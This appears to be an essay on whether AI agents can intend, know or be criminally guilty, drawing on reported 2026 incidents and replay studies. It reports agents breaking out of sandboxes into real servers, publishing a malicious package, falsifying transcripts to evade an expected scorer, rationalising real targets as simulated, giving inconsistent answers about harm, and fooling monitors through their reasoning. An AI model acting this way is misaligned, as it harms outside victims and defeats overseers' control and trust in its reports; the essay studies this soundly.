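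Gervais and Nay argue that courts use intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and that it has never been simply a report of what was in somebody's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but a Virginia court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore propose a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They don't want AI systems to become legal persons, so responsibility would still fall on people and companies.

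They also ran two experiments on AI agents. One tested whether an agent kept pursuing its goal through a series of failures, and the other tested whether it devised negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. OpenAI's agents in July would have done well in both.

This account suits a court, which has to reach a decision even if philosophers never agree on what a model is. It is less useful to an investigator, because the law assigns this kind of intent to conduct afterwards. The same break-in might count as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. The functional account is more promising for finding out what an agent was trying to do, though its simple form needs some revision.

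### An agent that leaves to find an answer key

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner published a more careful version in 2018. Suppose an agent chooses action *a*, and let U(*a*) be how good it expects the result to be, given its own beliefs and preferences. Now imagine that some outcome *O* were guaranteed to turn out as *a* would make it turn out, whatever the agent did. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if at least one alternative, *b*, would then be as good as *a* or better:

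U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with *O* guaranteed)

In other words, the agent would no longer need to do *a*. If several outcomes must be guaranteed together for this to be true, the agent intends every outcome in the smallest such group.

Suppose an agent in a sandbox is given a test it can't pass without the answer key, which is on the internet. Passing has a utility of 10 for the agent. Leaving the sandbox takes effort, which subtracts 1, and damages a stranger's server, which doesn't change the agent's utility. Leaving therefore has a utility of 9, compared with 0 for staying.

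| Guaranteed outcome | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the answer key | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The agent has internet access, and so can fetch the key | 9 | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| The stranger's server is damaged | 9 | 0 | No |

The agent intends to get online and get the key. It doesn't intend the damage, even if it is certain the damage will happen. In the Model Penal Code's terms, it would then be causing the damage knowingly rather than purposely.

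The rule about groups matters when an agent has two reasons for leaving. Suppose the internet also holds notes on how the test is scored, worth another 5, so that leaving is now worth 14. If leaving didn't produce the key, the agent would still go, because the notes alone are worth more than the 1 lost by leaving. The simple functional test therefore wrongly implies that the agent doesn't intend to get the key. Under the formal definition, staying would be worth 10 if the key were guaranteed, 5 if the notes were, and 15 if both were. Only the last is more than 14, so the agent intends to get both.

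Nobody can get numbers like these directly from a language model, so Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), adapted the approach to let researchers infer a model's intentions from its behaviour. For the agent in the example, a tester could put the answer key inside the sandbox. If the agent then stays, it was leaving to get the key, but if it still leaves, it had some other reason, possibly a more worrying one.

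### Three things an agent might know

An agent might know that a boundary exists, that the target beyond it is real, or that crossing it is forbidden, and it can know one of these without knowing the others. A hotel guest who walks through a connecting door knows the door is there, but may think the next room is unoccupied or part of his booking.

Judging by what they wrote, the models differed in whether they recognised that they were acting outside their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was out of scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a replica. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings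 as simulated, but it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. It raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unconnected with the exercise in only 1%.

The words "recognised" and "assumed" need care here. Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" only to report what a reasoning trace contains, not to make claims about a mental state. They also separate evidence that an agent did something from evidence of why it did it, a distinction Anthropic learned the value of over the summer.

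### What the agents wrote

In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The traces did contain repeated references to the internet as a simulation. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to "recklessness", meaning persisting with a task even when this could lead to harm.

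The clearest example is the trace of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In one case, it noticed that PyPI's registration page seemed to belong to the real internet. It then reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, and decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

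This doesn't prove that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A motivated belief can be sincere, as when a man who is afraid of doctors decides that a lump is nothing serious. But if the model's conclusion came from the wish to carry on, or from whatever plays that role in a model, then the order of events in the trace is wrong. The belief appears there as the reason for the attack, when the drive to finish the task may have produced the belief.

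Asking the model directly gave inconsistent results. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could cause real harm, the model said they could in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read. When the model conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew this concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

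Anthropic also tried tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 234 actions, the trace referred to the environment as simulated, but in 44 of these the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

A trace can also mislead the people or programs that read it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed and it saw only the actions and their results. The investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem with the AI models they used to read transcripts. Wijk said these models were often swayed by the agents' reasoning and were "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short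 leash*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, their main research tool, had lied to them, although they did not notice it doing so.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

Traces are more convincing when they match what the agents did, and Wijk and colleagues could compare the two in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret "flags" that would show they had completed their tasks. But they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. The investigators understand that OpenAI had no such check, but much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, grew out of the agents' attempts to get round it.

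The agents' research into falsifying their own transcripts is good evidence that they were aware of the test's rules, because they would have had little reason to hide a permitted method. It is weaker evidence that they were aware of Hugging Face's rights, because they were trying to hide their methods from the scorer and may not have thought about those rights at all.

OpenAI calls its models' actions "unintended" and a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. "Unintended" here can only mean that OpenAI didn't want these actions. "Byproduct" describes the damage better than the break-in, and it is misleading if it means that the agents didn't aim to break in. They broke in to get information, so access to Hugging Face was a means under the formal definition.

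An experiment could help settle whether the agents mainly wanted test solutions from Hugging Face, as OpenAI's account suggests, or clues about the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues think. Investigators could replay the run and tell the agents that nobody will check how they obtained their flags. If the agents then submitted the flags and left Hugging Face alone, that would support Wijk and colleagues' view. The experiment requires access to the models. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

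### Replaying the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its own incidents. It took a transcript up to a chosen point, changed something the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses. If the model behaves differently after the change, its behaviour depended on the altered information, regardless of what it wrote in its trace.

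For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic varied the signs that the company was real and the signs that access was forbidden:

| What Anthropic added | Model acted against the real company's system | Model went beyond reading pages or data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
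| A message to the model that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already accepted that. Evidence that the act was forbidden had a large effect, so the model seems to have attacked partly because it assumed it had permission. It still made that assumption carelessly, questioning its authorization in only 1.5% of replays of key moments. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

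Mythos 5 behaved differently. When it was about to commit to the malicious package and was given stronger evidence that the internet was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as it did without the new evidence. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The model therefore seems to have acted despite being able to say that real harm was possible, and stopped only when this became certain. Whether that could amount to criminal recklessness is a separate question.

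The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did so when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. The real name therefore probably contributed to the model's decision to stop, but that decision was still lucky.

In another experiment, Anthropic told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task this way in every replay that began soon after its assigned target had gone offline. This experiment is close to the test that the formal definition suggests. The model didn't go on to the outside systems once it had an acceptable way to finish, so reaching them was probably a means of completing the task, and there is no sign that it wanted to get out for its own sake. The early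 version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times before its session ended, which supports the same interpretation.

### Telling the model that its target is a real person

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the AI Security Institute did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". In the most serious run, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas".

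Researchers at the institute (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed that run from just before the model submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access then produced the responses to the model's actions. For each model, the researchers ran 225 replays, 25 at each of nine levels from no added statements to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

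With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although that was the correct year. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated,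 whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends somewhat on the wording of the question, since it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. So whether it is accurate to say "the model knew" may depend on which question the model was asked.

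When told outright that a host was real, Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replays but not in the institute's. Where this information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The institute's statements were in a summary of past work, where they may have had less effect.

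Both sets of replays suggest that knowing an act is forbidden affects these models more than knowing that the victim is real. The prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of the institute's 25 replays, after 16 statements about the real world had stopped it in none. Opus 4.7 also responded much more to signs of prohibition than to signs of reality. This pattern is somewhat reassuring about the models' obedience, but it means that outsiders' safety depends on someone having thought to write the prohibition.

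### Do newer models know better?

Anthropic's newer models usually did better in the same situations. When Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 almost never declined when replayed from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. In 150 runs of a new simulated hacking test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

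The institute built 100 simulated scenarios of its own and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two tests measured different things, and Opus 5's rate was 31% in one and 1% in the other, so neither figure should be treated as the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

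It is also hard to tell why the newer models improved. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the institute's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Restraint can have other explanations too. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

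Simulated tests have the opposite problem when a model attacks. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its attacks broke the rules of the task, but they are poor evidence that it would knowingly harm a real person. In Anthropic's new test, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such conduct seriously, because the models in the July incidents called the real world a simulation just as readily.

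Finally, a replay measures how often a model does something, whereas a question about intention or knowledge is usually about a single event. This difference matters less when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays that contained the full set of statements about the maintainer, so it is hard to argue that the original attack happened only because the model lacked that information. When the model goes ahead in 45% of replays, as it did with the malicious package, the rate gives a fair idea of its disposition but doesn't explain why it acted as it did in the original run. Replays also start with the model's earlier actions in its context, which may push it to continue.

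## Can an AI system be guilty of a crime?

A prosecutor can't charge an AI system with a crime, because only a legal person can be a defendant and, unlike a company, an AI system is not a legal person. This would be true even if investigators proved that an agent meant to break into a server and knew that nobody had permitted it. The law could change, as it once did for companies, but legislators would first have to decide whether an AI system can deserve blame.

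### What guilt requires besides a state of mind

A four-year-old who takes another child's toy may well intend to take it and know whose it is. The law doesn't treat him as a thief, because guilt requires more than an act and a state of mind.

A defendant must also be able to weigh reasons for and against an action. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) connects this capacity with the defences of infancy and insanity. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart added that a person must have had a fair chance to do what the law expected. *Guilty Robots?* (Simmler and Markwalder, 2018) counts this condition among the foundations of the traditional view. Finally, it must be possible to punish the defendant. Hart defined punishment as something "normally considered unpleasant" that a legal authority deliberately imposes on an offender for an offence.

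The evidence on whether agents respond to reasons is mixed. In replays of their attacks, an explicit prohibition usually stopped Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, but evidence that the target was real usually made little difference. Like many small children, they responded to the rule but hardly at all to the reason for it.

The agents had lawful options. OpenAI gave many of its agents impossible tasks, but those agents could have accepted failure. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't end its broken task, but nothing forced it to attack anybody. It is harder to say whether training had left these models able to choose to fail.

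Being punishable is the condition for criminal guilt that AI agents meet least well. An agent has no liberty or savings to lose. Its developer can retrain the model or delete its weights, but developers also do this to outdated models, so it would be hard to distinguish punishment from routine maintenance.

### Children, insanity, automatism and companies

The law already has rules for defendants who lack some part of what guilt requires:

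| Defendant | How the law usually treats them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A young child | Cannot commit a crime below a fixed age, which is 10 in England and Wales | The law presumes that the child lacks capacity, however bright the child is |
| Someone with a severe mental illness | Not guilty if, on the traditional test, the illness kept them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong | They lacked capacity at the time |
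| A driver who loses control while a swarm of bees attacks him | Not guilty, under the rule on automatism | His movements were not a voluntary act |
| A company | Guilty, if an employee committed the crime in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit | The law attributes the employee's state of mind to the company |

Automatism may be the closest fit for software, though an imperfect one. The Model Penal Code requires a voluntary act and excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. Abbott and Sarch quote the view that only movements guided by conscious mental representations count as voluntary. If that is right and an AI agent isn't conscious, it never acts in the legal sense and could not be guilty even of a strict-liability offence. But unlike a convulsion, an agent can change course when it meets an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up a new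 message board within a day of the restart.

Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, which made them somewhat like a defendant who is deluded about what he is doing, except that other people had caused the delusion. The company rule is less helpful because it requires a guilty employee. If nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, there was no guilty intention to attribute to the agents.

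Children seem to be the closest comparison. A child can plan, lie and break a rule on purpose, but courts still look for an adult to hold responsible.

### Hallevy's three models

Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel, is the best-known defender of convicting AI systems of crimes. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models of liability, which lead to different results when an agent breaks into a third party's server.

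Under the first model, perpetration via another, the agent is an innocent instrument. Abbott and Sarch compare it to a five-year-old whom an adult sends to deliver drugs. The adult commits the crime. If a manager tells an agent to break into a rival's server, the manager is as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself. The model applies only if the manager intended the break-in or at least knew it would happen, so it doesn't cover a developer who wanted the agent to stay in its sandbox.

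The natural and probable consequence model covers crimes that the people behind the agent should have foreseen. In one version, they planned a crime and the agent committed a different one, as when the manager orders the agent to copy his rival's price list and the agent also deletes the server's backups to hide the copying. In the other version, they planned no crime but were careless.

Abbott and Sarch object that the model's name comes from a doctrine about accomplices, which applies only to people who already meant to help with some crime. The version of the model that covers carelessness is negligence, which is an offence only where a statute makes it one. The main American computer-crime statute requires intentional access, so a careless tester would not be guilty of breaking into the server under this model.

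Under direct liability, the agent itself is guilty if it meets every element of the offence. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, as a means to an end, and recognised that the attack was out of scope. If a functional account of intention and knowledge is enough, they would be guilty under Hallevy's model. Hallevy sees "no substantive legal difference" between holding companies and AI systems criminally liable.

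The four-year-old with the toy is a problem for this model because he also meets the elements of theft. The law acquits him under a separate rule about capacity, so meeting the elements can't be sufficient for guilt. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a fine on a company affects people who can change its behavior.

In the preface to a later book, Hallevy grants that perhaps technological systems should bear no criminal liability, "at least yet". But he thinks the odd result that they do bear it is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change. His argument is a fair warning to lawyers who define a crime as only a list of elements, but criminal law's existing rules on capacity already offer a way to avoid that result.

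### The case for punishing AI systems

Abbott and Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crime" for the situation where the case for punishing an AI system is strongest. In this situation, the system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. In their example, a program that buys course materials for Harvard students learns to order radioactive material, and students die. No one could have foreseen what the program would learn, and everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

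A case can also be hard because many people made mistakes too small to prosecute. Abbott and Sarch think that criminalising every momentary lapse would be intolerably invasive. Anthropic's July incidents may be an example, since the open internet connection seems to have resulted from a misunderstanding between two companies.

Abbott and Sarch find two main benefits in punishing the system. The threat of losing a valuable model could make developers and owners more careful, and a conviction would publicly condemn what happened to the victims. They cite the law professor Christina Mulligan, who argues that people harmed by a robot may need revenge on the robot itself to feel satisfied. It is unclear whether punishing software would satisfy them. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call for research on this and warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the public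 expects and what the law delivers. Abbott and Sarch add that public support for a punishment doesn't make it just.

They address the problem of capacity by separating legal culpability from moral blame. They argue that a defendant is legally culpable if its conduct shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. Suppose a company learns through its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, but does nothing to stop it. Its conduct shows insufficient regard even though the company has no feelings about the town. An AI system that can take account of people's interests and of the law, but acts as if they hardly mattered, might be culpable in the same way.

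They also answer the objection that something without feelings can't be punished. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, but his imprisonment was still a punishment because most people would find prison unpleasant. By the same reasoning, shutting down an AI system might count as punishment. If it doesn't, a court could convict the system without punishing it.

One can object that "regard" is an attitude, and an agent may have no attitude to its victims. A smoke alarm that fails to go off doesn't show insufficient regard for the people in the house. Abbott and Sarch could reply that courts infer people's attitudes from their conduct, and that an agent, unlike the alarm, can change its conduct when it learns of a reason to. This reply depends on evidence that agents respond to the right reasons, and that evidence is poor for Mythos 5.

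Abbott and Sarch still conclude that the law should not punish AI systems. They fear that making the systems legal persons, which punishment would require, could lead to "rights creep", in which an entity that starts with only duties gradually acquires rights, as American companies have. Courts would also need expensive expert evidence about the system's state of mind, and people might come to trust AI systems as if they were human.

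Abbott and Sarch believe that less drastic measures would bring most of the benefits. They suggest new offences for people who carelessly design, test or operate AI systems. They also propose that each system have a "Responsible Person" who would answer for failing to supervise it. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer by default. Wider civil liability or an insurance fund could compensate victims.

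Part of Abbott and Sarch's argument was that there had been no prominent cases of Hard AI Crime by 2019. The incidents of 2026 have weakened this point, but they have not much strengthened the case for punishing machines. In each of the main incidents, investigators eventually identified the organisation running the agents, although this took four months in the RubyGems case. The alternatives that Abbott and Sarch prefer could therefore have applied to those organisations.

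### Guilt as something society ascribes

Simmler and Markwalder argue that guilt is something people ascribe to one another, and that capacity is not a fact an expert can discover. Traditional theory bases guilt on free will, but nobody can prove that a human defendant could have acted otherwise. Courts convict people anyway because society treats them as free. On this view, people could in principle ascribe guilt to a machine too.

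In their view, this ascription depends on what criminal law is for, so it isn't arbitrary. They distinguish two ways of reacting to a disappointed expectation. If an umbrella leaks, its owner learns not to rely on it. If a neighbour steals her bicycle, she may buy a better lock, but she still insists that he should not have taken it. Punishment expresses this insistence publicly and so maintains the rule. An AI system could be guilty once people reacted to its misconduct as they do to the neighbour's theft rather than as they do to the leaking umbrella.

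In 2018 Simmler and Markwalder thought society did not yet regard AI systems as capable of guilt. Reactions to the July break-in were mixed on this point. OpenAI quarantined the main model, as one might do with a faulty product. Jeffrey Ladish's complaint that the models "did it anyway" sounded more like blaming a person for wrongdoing.

Simmler and Markwalder discuss several objections from German-speaking criminal lawyers. Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend argue that intelligent agents don't understand themselves as having a past and a future, and can't grasp rights and obligations. Wolfgang Wohlers holds that a defendant must be able to experience punishment as a personal evil. Simmler and Markwalder reply that companies experience nothing, yet many countries punish them. They add that punishment works mainly as a symbol. If it had to change the offender, the existing system would already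 be hard to justify, because criminologists disagree about whether punishment does that.

These replies are reasonable, but the theory has a deeper problem because it gives no easy way to tell when people have blamed the wrong thing. Courts in medieval and early modern Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children. The trials may have reassured the townspeople that the rule against killing still held, and on this theory it is hard to explain why the pigs were not guilty. Simmler and Markwalder would say that a pig is not an agent that people now expect to obey the law. That explains why the trials died out, but it doesn't show that they were a mistake. Their account is more convincing as a prediction of when courts might begin to convict machines than as a reason to do so.

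### Deterrence without blame

Lagioia and Sartor (2020), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, ask whether an AI system can perform the prohibited act and have the required mental state. They ask separately whether it has capacity, meaning the cognitive abilities that responsibility requires. A system might meet the first two conditions and fail the third.

The Random Darknet Shopper was a program that two artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, among other things, and in 2015 the Swiss police seized it together with its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The program picked items at random, so it bought drugs without specifically choosing to. OpenAI's agents are a better test of the distinction between performing an act and choosing it, because they selected their target and planned the attack.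 That leaves capacity as the main obstacle to calling them guilty.

Simmler and Markwalder would object that Lagioia and Sartor treat capacity as a property of the machine when it is a status that society confers. But the law also considers facts about a defendant's mind. When someone pleads insanity, psychiatrists examine him and courts hear the evidence, even if society decides how ill he must be to be excused.

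If AI systems lack the capacity for guilt, the law could aim only to influence what they do, without blaming them. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, propose such a system of deterrence, separate from criminal law. It draws on the economic theory of crime, in which a rational offender commits a crime only if the gain exceeds the expected punishment. They argue that a machine can fit this theory, and call such a machine *machina economica*. It can weigh a possible sanction against the gain from a crime, even if it does not deserve blame.

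Let *b* be the agent's gain from an offence, *p* the probability that somebody detects it and *s* the size of the sanction. The agent is deterred if

*p* × *s* > *b*

Suppose an agent gains 9 by leaving a sandbox to get an answer key and 0 by staying. If the sanction is 30 and the chance of detection is one half, the expected sanction is 15, so the agent stays. But if the agent can reduce the chance of detection to one tenth by falsifying its transcript, the expected sanction falls to 3, so it leaves.

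An agent that responds only to expected sanctions also has a reason to hide what it does. OpenAI's agents looked into falsifying their transcripts for much the same reason. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly report experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor.

A developer could avoid this by making the agent count the full penalty for an offence whether or not anyone would notice, which in effect sets *p* to 1. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding. But the deterrence would come from the agent's design, and no court would need to impose a sanction. Abbott and Sarch likewise suggest that designing a system to follow the law from the start may work better than making it respond to convictions.

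A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law places AI agents between persons and things. It accepts that they may commit crimes intentionally but considers them no more culpable than children. Developers would build an "AI deterrence formula" into their agents. Only people who failed to do so, or who carelessly delegated their tasks to an agent, could be punished.

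### Duties without guilt

A legislature could also impose legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, calls an entity with duties but not necessarily any rights a "legal actor". Animals can't have this status, and a New York court remarked in 2014 that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". According to the paper, AI agents are different because they can read laws written in ordinary language, reason about them and try to comply.

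The proposal would require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the person they serve. They compare a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop him. The machine that Nerantzi and Sartor describe avoids crime because of the bad consequences, so it might behave in much the same way.

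Under this proposal, no court would try or punish the agent. Sanctions such as fines and civil liability would fall on people who develop, possess or use henchmen. In the most sensitive settings, especially government, anyone wanting to use an agent would first have to show that it followed the law. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect perfect obedience, and are unsure which laws beyond the most basic ones an agent should have to follow.

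Many of these laws depend on a mental state, so the proposal needs a way to attribute one to an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the objection that giving duties to software treats it too much like a human. Abbott and Sarch sketch tests that would avoid most of this difficulty, because they depend only on what a system is disposed to do. Under these tests, a system would intend an outcome if it monitored its circumstances and adjusted its behaviour to make the outcome more likely. It would know something if, for example, it affirmed it when asked, relied on it in its plans, and changed those plans on learning it was false.

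Tests of what an AI system knew can give conflicting results. In the AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5's answers indicated that it knew its attack would harm a real person, but its conduct indicated that it didn't. A court would need a rule for resolving such conflicts. Designers can avoid the question of what an agent knew by building it to stop whenever it has serious doubts about whether an action is lawful.

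Even a law-following agent can be wrong about the facts. If it has convinced itself that a company's servers aren't real, it will not think any law protects them. This seems to have happened in several of Anthropic's incidents. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow an agent to take some legal risks, so it matters a great deal how much doubt the agent may ignore.

An AI system may also understand the law without being motivated to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default, which is why they want a duty to design agents that do. Explicit prohibitions worked in the replays, which suggests that this could work. But reminders lost much of their effect as the model read on, so a list of laws at the top of a prompt would probably not be enough.

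### "Deviant, not criminal"

Lemieux and Abouzeid would drop criminal terms for AI systems because such terms imply intent and culpability that they say the systems don't have. They also object to "misalignment", which they call the developer's word, because it directs attention to what is wrong with the model and away from the victims, registries and platforms outside the company. They prefer "deviant", which requires only a departure from someone's rule.

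The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that crime can result when a society stresses a goal more than the legitimate ways of reaching it, because some people will find other ways. He called this response "innovation". His theory fits the ExploitGym test well, because OpenAI gave its agents a goal that many of them had no permitted way to reach. It also suggests remedies, such as setting feasible tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to stop. Giving agents a way to stop worked when Anthropic tried it early enough in replays with its internal research model.

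This is a useful way to study incidents because investigators can recommend a repair without first settling the question of guilt. But Lemieux and Abouzeid go further than they need to when they say the systems have no intent. On a functional account, OpenAI's agents did intend to enter Hugging Face's servers. It would be enough to say that nobody has shown the systems to be culpable. Another disadvantage is that "deviant" in ordinary English is mostly an insult for people.

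The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli distinguishes between deviant, unlawful and criminal machine behaviour. "Unlawful" is a helpful middle term because it describes access that broke a legal rule without implying that the machine was guilty.

### Would machine guilt protect companies?

Critics of the phrase "going rogue" worry that it shifts responsibility from a company to its software, and convicting the software of a crime could do so far more effectively. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a related argument about legal personhood in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She points out that for two thousand years the law has dealt with non-human persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and prosecuted. An AI agent with only legal personhood might have no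 such representative and no assets, so a victim could win a case against it and collect nothing.

In principle, convicting a machine need not let anybody else off, because one defendant's guilt does not reduce another's. For example, courts can convict both a company and the employee who committed the crime on its behalf. So talk of machine guilt does not necessarily protect companies.

The complaint is more persuasive about causation. Criminal law often treats the free and informed act of a responsible adult as breaking the link between an earlier person's conduct and the harm. If a builder carelessly leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, the burglar is to blame for the burglary. But if a toddler climbs the ladder and falls, the builder can't excuse himself by saying that the toddler chose to climb. A company could try to argue that its AI agent's act broke the link if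 the law treated the agent as a responsible adult, but not if the law treats agents like children.

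## When are the people and companies behind it criminally responsible?

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor seeking a conviction for the July break-in would have to prove that OpenAI or one of its employees committed a crime. That would be fairly easy if a manager had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is much harder when agents stray during a test, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who meant to get into a computer or damage one. Letting an agent out through carelessness, even extreme carelessness, is probably not a crime under the Act as it stands.

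### What the hacking offences require

Section 1030(a)(2) of the Act covers obtaining information, and section 1030(a)(5) covers damage:

| Offence | Mental element for the act | Mental element for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access, without authorization or beyond it | None, and no damage is necessary |
| (a)(5)(A), damage by sending code or commands | Knowingly causing the transmission | Intentional damage |
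| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional access without authorization | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C), other damage | Intentional access without authorization | None, but there must be both damage and loss |

Suppose a student deliberately gets into his professor's computer by guessing the password, and reads next week's exam paper. He has committed the (a)(2) offence even if he changes nothing. If he sends a command intending to wipe the file, (a)(5)(A) applies. If he runs a program that he knows might crash the server, and it does, he has recklessly caused damage under (a)(5)(B). If the crash is a complete surprise to him, he may still be guilty under (a)(5)(C), provided the university suffers a loss.

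The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so copying a file probably doesn't count. At Hugging Face, the agents mostly copied data, though they also altered a private code repository and ran their own commands on live servers. Damage is clearer in the case where Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records.

In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly", the word used in the Act's predecessor, with "intentionally". A Senate committee explained that the change was meant to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

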